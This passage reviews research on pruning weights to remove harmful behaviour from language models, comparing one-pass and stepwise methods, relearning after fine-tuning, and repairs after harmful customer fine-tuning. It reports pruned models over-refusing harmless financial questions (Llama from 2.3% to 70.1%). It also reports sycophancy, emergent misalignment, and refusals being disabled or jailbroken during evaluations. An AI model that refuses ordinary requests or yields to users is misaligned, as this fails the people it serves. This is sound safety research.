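The one-pass model lost 3% of the weights in every component at once, so it differs from the greedy and beam models in both the number of steps and how the pruning budget is divided among components. A full comparison would need all four combinations of these two factors, and the paper covers only two.

| Division of the budget | One step | Many steps with re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
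| Same share from every component | Utility 2.70, unsafe rate 11.2% | Not tested |
| Selected components only | Not tested | Utility 6.96–7.13, unsafe rate 1.17–1.67% |

Both missing versions should be quick to make, since greedy pruning took under eight minutes. The targeted single pass would rank the components once and cut 10% from each of the top 27 at the same time. The uniform stepwise version would remove 0.1% of the weights from every component, re-score, and repeat this for a total of thirty rounds. All four versions should have the same total sparsity and the same chance to pick the best model along the way. At present only the stepwise methods have that chance. Targeting would explain almost the whole gap if the targeted single pass kept utility near 7, while a fall to around 3 would mean that the steps matter too.

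There are reasons to expect the first outcome, at least for utility. When Wang and colleagues removed 20% of Llama-2-7B, pruning in many steps gave only about 5% lower perplexity than pruning in one, and cuts of 1–3% leave even less room for interactions between removals. Ordinary Wanda removed 50% of LLaMA-7B's weights without ruining the model, so the 3% cut that wrecked Mistral-7B must have removed weights that the model badly needs.

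The ratio score makes that possible because it ranks whole input features and ignores their absolute size. A uniform 3% pass therefore removes about 123 of the 4,096 columns in each matrix that takes the hidden state as input. If one of the outsized features described earlier is somewhat more active on unsafe answers, the pass can remove it from many matrices at once. The stepwise methods did not prune any of these matrices. This explanation is a conjecture, but restricting the one-pass cut to attention output projections and second MLP matrices would test it.

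Re-scoring may matter more for the unsafe rate, because it can find backup components that a single pass leaves in place. Pochinkov and Schoots give this as a reason for pruning in steps, and they ran an experiment close to the missing comparison. They used their ratio score for whole neurons to remove coding ability, both in one step and in many steps with re-scoring. The stepwise version did only slightly better.

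They also made a single targeted cut to Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic text, removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU accuracy fell from 33.6% to 33.0% and perplexity rose from 7.90 to 7.94. This was an easy test because the model produced so little toxic text to begin with, but it shows that a single cut chosen by a ratio score can leave a model almost undamaged. Orgad and colleagues also prune in one targeted pass, but they use a different score and remove far fewer weights, so their results can't fill the empty cell for Mistral-7B.

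Si and colleagues report the one-pass and greedy versions only for Mistral-7B. The finding that pruning in one pass ruins a model while pruning in steps preserves it therefore rests on a single model, and on a single pass that did not target particular components.

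## Removing a behaviour in a single targeted pass

Orgad and colleagues provide the best evidence that good targeting alone can protect a model's utility. They used different models than Si and colleagues did and pruned much less. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), scores every weight once and zeroes the selected weights together, without retraining. Harmful answers fell sharply, while most ordinary benchmark scores fell by only a few points.

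### How B-TAP chooses its weights

The main tests cover Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. To build the harmful calibration set, Orgad and colleagues disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The benign set has 412 examples that aren't safety-related from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers. B-TAP prunes the weights that most support the harmful answers, except those that also rank highly for the benign examples (the signed set difference described earlier).

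The targeted pass removes about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights. In Llama, that is at most about 80,000 of eight billion weights. This share is roughly a thousandth of the share that Si and colleagues appear to have cut from Mistral-7B.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of how much the weights most important for harmful answers overlap with those most important for benign tasks. For Llama, the harmful group is the top 0.004% of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices, or about 280,000. If B-TAP cut no more than 80,000 of them, the other 70% or so must also have been in the protected group, the top 0.07% for benign tasks. By chance, only 0.07% of the harmful group would be in it. So most of the weights that harmful answers rely on heavily seem to be needed for ordinary writing too, and B-TAP cuts the minority that aren't. Orgad and colleagues also note that the pruned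 weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

### What the cut removed and what it left

A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 (a refusal, or nothing useful) to 1 (a specific, usable answer to the harmful request). A pruned model could get a low score just by refusing more often, so Orgad and colleagues also used techniques that push a model to answer anyway. In the hardest test, they disabled its refusals as well.

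These are the appendix figures for two of the models. The harmfulness scores come from AdvBench requests, with the models pushed to answer.

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Reasoning and language tests, average | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

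"Largely intact" is a fair description of the benchmark scores, though a drop of four or five points is not negligible for so little pruning. The researchers chose their settings partly to protect trivia accuracy, so the other tests are better evidence that the damage is limited.

The harmfulness results are weaker on new requests. For the final evaluation, Orgad and colleagues used five categories from a separate dataset, HEx-PHI: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. With refusals disabled and the model pushed to answer, Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after pruning. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). The appendix gives no scores for the unpruned Qwen models on this test, but they scored about 0.65 on AdvBench requests under the same conditions. The hardest test therefore shows a large reduction in Qwen 14B and partial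 reductions in Llama and Qwen 32B.

Under those conditions, the pruned models often wrote repetitive or incoherent text about harmful subjects. Under five other kinds of attack, average harmfulness fell by 32% to more than 99%. Among the prompt-based attacks, pruning was least effective against very long prompts, where Llama's score fell from 0.43 to 0.24. At one intermediate prompt length, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original.

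Two controls suggest that it matters which weights are pruned, not just how many. Orgad and colleagues pruned random sets of weights with similar magnitudes and the same number from each matrix as in the original pruning, and neither harmfulness nor utility changed noticeably. They also kept the top-ranked harmful weights and pruned the next-ranked group instead. This reduced harmfulness, but by less than the original pruning, especially under stronger attacks and in the Qwen models. In Llama, it also damaged instruction following more.

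The second control also indicates that B-TAP leaves behind weights that support harmful answers. Re-scoring after the first cut might find more of them, but the paper and its appendices report no version of B-TAP with repeated steps.

### The cost in refusals

Of the ordinary abilities tested, instruction following fell most. Orgad and colleagues inspected the pruned models and found that they had become more cautious and tended to refuse too often. They infer that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusal.

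They measured this on harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Answers with an apology, before | Answers with an apology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.9% |

The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered, which is irritating but tolerable. Llama became close to useless for these questions, and a developer could not have detected this from its trivia or reasoning scores.

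Pruned models also often refused to explain why a request was harmful. Qwen 14B refused 1% of the time before pruning and 99% after. When the researchers bypassed these refusals, the models retained most of their ability to explain the harm. Ratings of their explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen 14B.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models rely on different weights to write harmful content than to recognise and explain it. The results mostly support this, but pruning made Llama worse at recognition, raising the share of harmless requests it wrongly labelled as harmful from 2% to 32%.

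The knowledge behind the harmful answers also seems to survive pruning. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, much of the behaviour returned. A judge model rated the new answers less useful to a malicious user than those from unpruned models given the same training, and some had the form of a harmful answer without its substance. Even harmless fine-tuning, which is known to weaken refusals, raised the scores somewhat. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.04 with pruning and 0.30 without, while Qwen 32B scored 0.15 with pruning and 0.22 without.

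### One mechanism or several

Orgad and colleagues tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights, in which case a developer would need calibration data for all of them. They pruned weights selected using one category of AdvBench requests and measured the effect on another, excluding any request that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning based on one category reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. The selected weights also overlapped considerably between categories but hardly at all with weights selected for trivia questions.

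These shared weights are spread through the model. The researchers tried pruning the selected weights only within a run of consecutive layers. Five to seven layers, or 11% to 16% of each model, were enough to disable refusal. For harmful answers, the run had to cover half of Llama's layers to match the effect of pruning all the selected weights, and no run of half the layers or fewer was enough in either Qwen model.

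Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They ran models on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, copied internal activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the harmless run. The late layers had the largest effect, mainly through their MLPs.

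The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Ganguli and Moraffah look at one token, often the point where a model starts to refuse or comply, while Orgad and colleagues look at whole answers after getting past the refusal. A late layer can also matter a lot for the next token because it passes on what earlier layers have computed.

The unit removed matters as much as its location. Si and colleagues cut whole 10% slices from a few dozen matrices, and a method like that can't remove scattered weights without also removing many unrelated ones.

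### Separability depends on training

Orgad and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour becomes separable through alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer safer answers. They varied the sparsity and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness for a given loss of trivia accuracy. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5 points, pruning cut harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% in the base model, which has had no alignment training.

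Much of this could be extra refusal. The next table shows results with a loss of up to 10 points allowed, both with refusals left in place and with refusals disabled. For both columns, the researchers used requests from their validation set and pushed the model to answer.

| Model | Reduction, refusals in place | Reduction, refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.9% | 97.0% |
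| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Its 90.4% reduction looks as good as the others, but with refusals disabled and a 5-point limit on lost trivia accuracy, the reduction is only 12.2%. Pruning therefore mostly made Mistral refuse more, and its ability to write harmful answers remained closely tied to its other abilities.

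That bears directly on the work of Si and colleagues, who mainly tested a slightly earlier version of the same Mistral model. Their pruned model refused far more harmful requests but remained fairly easy to jailbreak. Both results would make sense if pruning mainly strengthened its refusals. Nobody has repeated their test with refusals disabled, so this explanation is inferred from a different version of the model and a different pruning method.

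OLMo is useful because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, pruning worked mainly through refusal, as it did in Mistral. After preference training (DPO), it also worked with refusals disabled. This is the strongest evidence for the alignment explanation, but it comes from one sequence of checkpoints. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the change could partly reflect additional training of any kind, since preference training came after supervised fine-tuning.

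The Qwen base models fit the explanation less well. With a 5-point limit, pruning cut harmfulness by 93.5% in the 14B base model, almost as much as in the instruction-tuned version (96.3%). Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training data already contained refusals, since the base model refused or gave a warning in 48% of its answers before pruning. That is plausible, but they didn't test the base models with refusals disabled, which would have shown whether anything beyond refusal was separable.

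The results also depended on model size. Qwen models showed no useful separation at 1.5 billion weights, separation with a considerable drawback at 7 billion, and the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

### Separability depends on the behaviour

As a control, Orgad and colleagues targeted factual knowledge with B-TAP, using the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions. As trivia accuracy fell, the models' ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The researchers conclude that factual knowledge isn't separable in the way harmful generation is.

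The comparison is somewhat biased against factual knowledge because StrongREJECT gives high scores to specific and relevant information. A model that has lost many facts should score lower even if nothing else is damaged. A more informative test would check whether the model can still write grammatically or reason about a supplied passage after losing those facts. Still, the control shows that the method does not automatically produce a clean separation.

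Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give a clearer example of entanglement in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They used B-TAP to reduce factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user seems to disagree. They scored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once and zeroed 1,000 in each model, about one in seven million.

On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 57.4% of the time before pruning and 37.5% after. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. Pruning also lowered the rate on a dataset not used to choose the weights (from 58.9% to 39.0%) and when users backed up their claim with an argument (from 89.7% to 55.4%). General benchmark scores changed little. A system prompt warning against sycophancy worked better than pruning on the new questions, at 21.8%, but much worse when users gave an argument, at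 79.2%.

Pruning also made the models respond less to good corrections. When Llama had the wrong answer and a reliable source supplied the right one, the correction raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14 before pruning and 2.86 after, a loss of 53%. Sycophancy weakened less, with a user's false claim losing 35% of its effect (5.59 to 3.63). Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with the false claim losing 42% of its effect and the reliable correction 25%.

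Shapira and colleagues also selected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions, and about a third matched those selected for sycophancy. By comparison, repeated selections for sycophancy with different random samples shared 70–85% of their weights. The two behaviours clearly use some of the same weights, but a different cut might still separate them. The benign calibration set deliberately left out examples of useful correction, so B-TAP had no information it could use to protect that behaviour. The obvious next test is to add such examples.

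Emergent misalignment looks more separable. In this effect, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues used three kinds: bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice and risky financial advice. For each one, they:

1. Fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples.
2. Had that copy answer 1,000 further prompts, and used its answers to choose weights in the original model.
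3. Pruned the original model and then fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. Pruning reduced the rate of such answers for all three models and all three subjects. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one kind of bad advice also helped when the fine-tuning used another. Removing random weights had no such effect, and pruning designed for harmful requests helped only occasionally, so the two problems seem to depend largely on different weights.

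The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice as readily as unpruned ones, which rules out the simplest explanation, that pruning had stopped them from learning at all. However, Qwen 14B lost a significant amount of coding ability after the pruning based on sports advice.

Pochinkov and Schoots found in 2024 that some skills are easier than others to remove without harming the rest. In the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion weights, reducing coding accuracy by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. By contrast, they made an image classifier stop recognising rockets entirely, while its accuracy on the other 99 classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%.

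They also found coding harder to remove cleanly from Pythia, which its developers trained without dropout, than from three model families trained with it. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. Those families also differ from Pythia in other ways, including their training data, so the explanation needs a controlled test.

### One step and many steps on the same model

Pochinkov and Schoots also ran the most direct comparison of iterative and one-shot pruning for removing a behaviour. They removed coding ability from OPT-1.3B by pruning the MLP neurons with the highest ratio scores. The iterative version removed 2% of the neurons at a time and re-scored the rest after each cut. The one-shot version ranked the neurons once in the intact model and removed the top 2%, 4%, 6% and so on.

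With light pruning, the one-shot version did slightly better than the iterative one, but the difference was close to the range of statistical error. With heavy one-shot pruning, coding performance unexpectedly recovered in part as the researchers removed more neurons. Overall, they rate iterative pruning slightly better and use it for their other experiments.

They don't explain the recovery. Some of the neurons removed later may have been interfering with the remaining coding ability, much as removing the second of two cancelling weights undoes the damage from removing the first. A ranking from the intact model can't account for that. But the result comes from one small model and one skill, and even the smallest cut was large compared with B-TAP's. OPT-1.3B has about 800 million MLP weights, so a 2% step removes about 16 million of them, or 1.2% of the model.

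Re-scoring did not prevent a much worse failure in Llama-2-7B. One cut of 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons removed toxic text and barely changed the MMLU score. After a second cut of the same size, MMLU accuracy fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots blame the loss of a few "critical neurons" in the MLPs, since pruning only attention neurons never caused a collapse. They suspect that the critical neurons are those with very large activations, which affect how the model rescales its hidden state.

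A ratio score ignores absolute importance, so it is poorly suited to avoiding such neurons. B-TAP would probably protect their weights, which should rank near the top for benign tasks. Here the choice of score mattered more than the number of steps.

No later study of behaviour removal seems to have repeated the one-step comparison. Hinostroza and colleagues compared one-shot and iterative pruning in 2026, but for compression. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) used a simple greedy method and notes that a more sophisticated one might be better at keeping some skills while removing others. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) objects that how pruning-based removal affects a model's overall abilities is still unknown. B-TAP's broad set of benchmarks partly answers this, but only for one-pass pruning.

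### What step count can and can't explain

The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the result.

| Study | What it cuts | Score | Share removed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Single weights | Signed first-order, minus protected weights | Up to 0.001% of the model | One |
| Shapira and colleagues | Single weights | Signed first-order, minus protected weights | About 0.00001% of the model | One |
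| Pochinkov and Schoots, OPT-1.3B | MLP neurons | Ratio of activations | 2% of MLP neurons or more | One and many |
| Pochinkov and Schoots, Llama-2-7B | MLP and attention neurons | Ratio of activations | 0.5% of each per step | One, then a second that failed |
| Si and colleagues, uniform | Weights in every component | Ratio of Wanda scores | Probably 3% of each component | One |
| Si and colleagues, targeted | Weights in selected components | Ratio of Wanda scores | About 1.1% of the model (estimated) | Many |

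In two B-TAP studies and the toxicity experiment on Llama-2-7B, models kept most of their utility after a single pruning pass, so repeated steps aren't necessary for preserving it. Using a single pass is therefore not enough to explain why uniform pruning by Si and colleagues ruined Mistral-7B.

B-TAP's results don't show whether a targeted single pass would have worked on Mistral. B-TAP's cut is a thousand times smaller than the one made to Mistral, so the removed weights have far fewer chances to interact. It also removes single weights, which avoids the unintended damage of deleting whole neurons, and its protected group helps prevent the loss of critical weights. Any of these differences could explain B-TAP's better utility.

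The results also do not show that one step is the best choice for B-TAP itself. Shapira and colleagues point out that removing few weights does not guarantee that their interactions are small. Even 80,000 weights form 3.2 billion pairs.

A stepwise B-TAP would be easy to test. The researchers could remove a tenth of the targeted weights, recompute both sets of scores, and repeat until they had removed the same total as before. That would take ten rounds of scoring on 824 short examples and no retraining. Utility could improve only a little, since most benchmarks fell by only a few points. There is more room to reduce harmfulness, because Llama still scored 0.35 and Qwen 32B 0.46 in the hardest test. If backup weights are responsible, re-scoring should lower those harmfulness scores.

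## Whether the behaviour returns after further training

A pruned model that has stopped producing a behaviour may start again after fine-tuning. How easily that happens depends on what the pruning did. It may have removed the knowledge behind the behaviour, left the knowledge but made the model unable to use it in an answer, or made the model more likely to refuse. All three lower the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests.

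### Telling the three outcomes apart

Two further measurements can show whether pruning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. The first is to repeat the test with refusals disabled, or with the opening of the answer already written. If the behaviour comes back at once, pruning mainly added refusals. The second is to train the pruned model briefly on some of the removed examples and test it on others. If it recovers answers that were not in the retraining data, the pruned model must still have had the knowledge.

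*Erase or Hide?* (2025) applies this second test to five unlearning methods, which fine-tune a model to forget chosen data. After training on 10% or 30% of the forgotten items, the models recovered a substantial part of the rest.

Brief training can also teach a skill from scratch, so the test needs a control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the forgotten data as its standard, and finds that unlearned models can recover forgotten content even from separate, harmless training data. Retraining a large model without any data on a topic such as malware is too expensive, so many of these studies use invented facts instead.

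| Outcome | With refusals disabled | After brief training on other removed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gone | Behaviour stays away | Returns no faster than in a model that never had it |
| Path broken | Behaviour stays away or is poor | Returns quickly |
| More refusals | Behaviour returns | Little or no training needed |

The Mistral model that Si and colleagues pruned looks most like the third case, since it refused far more often. B-TAP looks more like the second case, because harmful answers stayed rarer with refusals disabled. However, Orgad and colleagues largely restored the harmful answers by fine-tuning on harmful examples.

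### An early test with place names

In an early study of relearning after pruning, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They then pruned the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, pruning reduced the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

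This shows that half a network can learn the task again, but it is weak evidence about whether any knowledge survived. The retraining data included labels for the place names, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes, so retraining was not much faster than learning the task the first time. The pruning was also less precise than the DistilBERT result suggests. In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

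Lo and colleagues also report that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the share of neurons strongly tied to place names fell from 22% to 9% in the last layer and rose from 14% to 20% two layers earlier. They say that random pruning did not produce the same shift, but their figures for DistilGPT2 are inconsistent. For the last layer of the unpruned model, one table gives 26% and another gives 7%. The second table's "before" and "after" columns may be swapped. If so, random pruning moved the concept too, and the shift comes from losing half the neurons, regardless of which ones.

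### How much comes back, and how fast

The most direct recent test is by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They removed facts about fictitious people from Llama models and then fine-tuned for one pass through the data. They measured what remained by extraction strength:

$$\text{ES} = 1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the forgotten answer and $k$ is the length of the shortest opening from which the model completes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.25.

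Among the methods the study compares, RMU disrupts the model's hidden states on the text to forget, and NPO trains the model away from the forgotten answers. The neuron method is Pochinkov and Schoots's. The researchers' own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), zeroes single MLP weights in one pass. It chooses large weights whose inputs are more active on the text to forget than on the text to retain. These are the averages for the 1B model, where utility combines nine measures of performance on the retained material.

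| Method | Utility after removal | ES after removal | ES after training on retained data | ES after training on forgotten data | ES after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the facts | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| Neuron pruning | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.237 |
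| FRP | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |

The first row is the control, a model that learned almost nothing about the facts from one pass of training. The same training raised the RMU model's score from 0.105 to 0.742, so RMU had evidently hidden the facts without removing them. Even training on retained data alone, which contained none of the forgotten answers, brought many of them back.

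In this model, the behaviour returned less after both kinds of pruning, but utility fell considerably. The advantage is less clear on the 3B model. After training on both kinds of data, the score for neuron pruning rose from 0.187 to 0.443. FRP reached only 0.195, against 0.281 for NPO, but FRP also had lower utility after removal (0.555 against 0.663). After training on retained data alone, NPO had both a lower score and higher utility than this version of FRP. The claim in the paper's introduction that FRP beats strong baselines at every matched level of utility is therefore too strong.

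Chen and colleagues also tested hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, using multiple-choice questions and a 14B Qwen model that initially answered 58.3% correctly. RMU lowered accuracy to 47.9%, and one pass of harmless training raised it to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. The same training did not restore accuracy after neuron pruning (51.5% before training, 51.3% after) or FRP (42.9% before, 41.7% after). FRP also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, so some of its effect was general damage.

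Their explanation for why these cuts last starts from the gradient of a weight:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_{ti}}\,x_{tj}$$

where $y_{ti}$ is output $i$ at token $t$. If input feature $j$ is silent on the new training text, every $x_{tj}$ is zero and the weight doesn't move. A cut in such a place therefore survives harmless training, but training on the forgotten material makes the feature active again and removes this protection. The argument works less well when the feature is merely quiet. The researchers trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update, so a weight with small but consistent gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients.

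A simpler explanation may matter as much, which is that the retraining was too short to undo FRP's large weight changes. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, here 0.00001, so the 50 or so steps of training on forgotten data could move it by about 0.0005. Based on the published size of FRP's edit to the 1B model, a typical removed weight was about 0.023. The training could restore only about 2% of that, so any recovery must have come mostly through other weights. RMU and NPO change the weights far less, and a short fine-tuning can more easily reverse those changes. The size of the edit can't fully explain the results, since neuron pruning made a larger total change than FRP and the model still recovered more. But the test provides little evidence about longer training.

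Other studies show that the amount of further training matters. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) retrained unlearned models on 200 forgotten examples, then measured how well they could recite the forgotten text.

| Method | Before retraining | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.4 | 33.8 | 91.0 |
| NPO with a retention term | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.5 |
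| PRISM (the paper's method) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 13.1 |

PRISM's forgetting looks almost permanent after 50 steps of further training, but not after 100. By then, the model's score for knowledge of the forgotten material, as opposed to exact recitation, had also risen from zero to 24.4.

*BLADE* (2026) reports that both its own unlearning method and a competing one become less effective after one pass of retraining on the forgotten data. Unlearning held up better in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025). When a model that takes images and text was retrained on 20% of the forgotten visual data until its accuracy levelled off, its accuracy on the forgotten questions rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

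A recovery curve is more informative than a single figure because whether the behaviour returns depends on how long further training runs. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a score for how hard the forgotten data is to relearn, estimated over a fixed number of training steps. Its theoretical guarantees assume a loss shaped like a single bowl, but the loss of a deep network does not have that shape.

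### Retraining between cuts

In iterative pruning, retraining after each cut repairs damage but may also rebuild the unwanted behaviour in the remaining weights. Keeping the pruned weights at zero doesn't prevent this, since backup components or newly trained weights can produce the behaviour instead.

No study described here tests whether a behaviour stays removed after a model is pruned, retrained and pruned again. Si and colleagues don't retrain between rounds of pruning. Lo and colleagues suggest that models may need editing throughout retraining, but in their own experiments they prune once and then retrain.

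Chen and colleagues again provide the closest evidence, because they trained their pruned models for one pass on retained data, as a recovery step would. They pruned the 1B model to ten sparsity levels and tested each version before and after that pass. The paper doesn't discuss one useful result, which comes from comparing a retrained model with a more lightly pruned one that wasn't retrained.

| Share of MLP weights removed | Retraining | Utility | Extraction strength |
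|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.520 | 0.107 |
| 1.5% | One pass | 0.521 | 0.126 |
| 1.5% | None | 0.477 | 0.090 |
| 3% | One pass | 0.482 | 0.100 |
| 2.5% | None | 0.431 | 0.070 |
| 5% | One pass | 0.421 | 0.076 |

In each pair, the two models have nearly the same utility, but the one without retraining has forgotten more. So although retraining restored utility, removing fewer weights would have worked at least as well. The exception is very light pruning, where removing 1% and retraining did slightly better than removing 0.5% and stopping. These figures come from a single round of pruning on one small model with one random seed. Re-scoring the weights and pruning again might remove whatever retraining had rebuilt.

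A developer could try to prevent the rebuilding through the choice of data or loss. Leaving harmful examples out of the retraining data is the obvious first step, but the results for RMU show that it isn't always enough. Another option is to add a term that keeps the loss on unwanted text high:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retrain}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unwanted}}$$

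Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training pushes the model away from the unwanted text. Such training may suppress that text only temporarily. GradDiff, an unlearning method that works this way, left the 1B model with an extraction strength of 0.123, which rose to 0.256 after ordinary training on retained data.

A proper test would run the same stepwise pruning three times, once with no retraining, once with ordinary retraining and once with retraining that includes the extra term. It would then fine-tune the three final models in the same way and measure the behaviour with refusals disabled.

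### Pruning after fine-tuning has damaged safety

Pruning can also come after the training that causes the harm. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo much of the model's safety training. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, wait until the customer's fine-tuning is finished and then prune once:

1. Run harmful questions and answers (2,000 in the standard setting) through the fine-tuned model.
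2. Compute a Wanda score for every weight.
3. Set the highest-scoring share to zero.

This lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 73.5% to 60.9% in Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with different amounts of harmful data mixed in. Accuracy on the task fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. Accuracy fell more on school maths, from 21.9% to 16.1%, while unsafe answers fell from 77.8% to 65.3%.

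Antidote's gains were modest. When a fifth of the sentiment data was harmful, it reduced unsafe answers from 79.4% to 64.6%. A model fine-tuned on clean data gave 52.3%, so Antidote removed a little over half of the increase caused by the harmful data. Masking a quarter of the weights lowered unsafe answers to 57.0%, but accuracy on the task dropped to 80.1%. The paper gives 20% as the standard share of weights to mask, though its main result exactly matches the one listed for 10%.

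It is also doubtful that Antidote specifically finds harmful weights, because scoring with harmless data instead of harmful data raised the average share of unsafe answers by only 1.1 points. This small difference is less surprising given that Antidote, unlike B-TAP, doesn't protect weights that matter for ordinary text. It is surprising that the model still works, since utility fell to zero when Chen and colleagues zeroed the top 3% of MLP weights by the same kind of score. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, so their mask may have covered only the small added matrices and not the base model, but their formula doesn't distinguish the two.

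### Removing parts of the update

Two later methods keep the original weights and remove parts of the fine-tuning update. Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.42. Ordinary pruning would set it to 0, while removing the update returns it to 0.50. This requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which a company offering fine-tuning as a service would have.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, call their method IRR, for identify, remove and recalibrate. They first train a copy of the original model on 1,000 harmful answers to make it unsafe. The difference between the original and the copy shows which direction is safer for each weight. If the customer's fine-tuning moved a weight in the opposite direction, and that weight matters for refusing harmful requests, IRR undoes the change. It then adjusts the remaining changes with a formula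 from Optimal Brain Surgeon to limit the loss of accuracy on the customer's task.

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, work with whole LoRA layers. They compare each layer's update with its projection onto a "safe" subspace, and discard the ten or so layers where the two differ most. The subspace comes from $M$, the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model:

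$$P = M(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top$$

This formula can't work as printed for a square matrix, such as those in Llama-2-7B's attention. If the inverse exists, then $P$ is the identity, so every update equals its own projection and every distance is zero. The code presumably does something else. A comparison with ten randomly chosen layers would show whether the ranking matters.

Both methods report much better results than Antidote. All the rows below use Llama-2-7B's chat version.

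| Method and fine-tuning data | Safety measure | Before | After | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRR, school maths | Safe answers to harmful requests | 80.1% | 99.6% | 43.1% | 42.9% |
| IRR, school maths | Safe answers to jailbreaks | 35.3% | 79.7% | 43.1% | 42.9% |
| IRR, code | Safe answers to harmful requests | 70.0% | 99.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA, dialogue summaries | Successful attacks | 25.3% | 6.9% | 31.0 | 30.9 |
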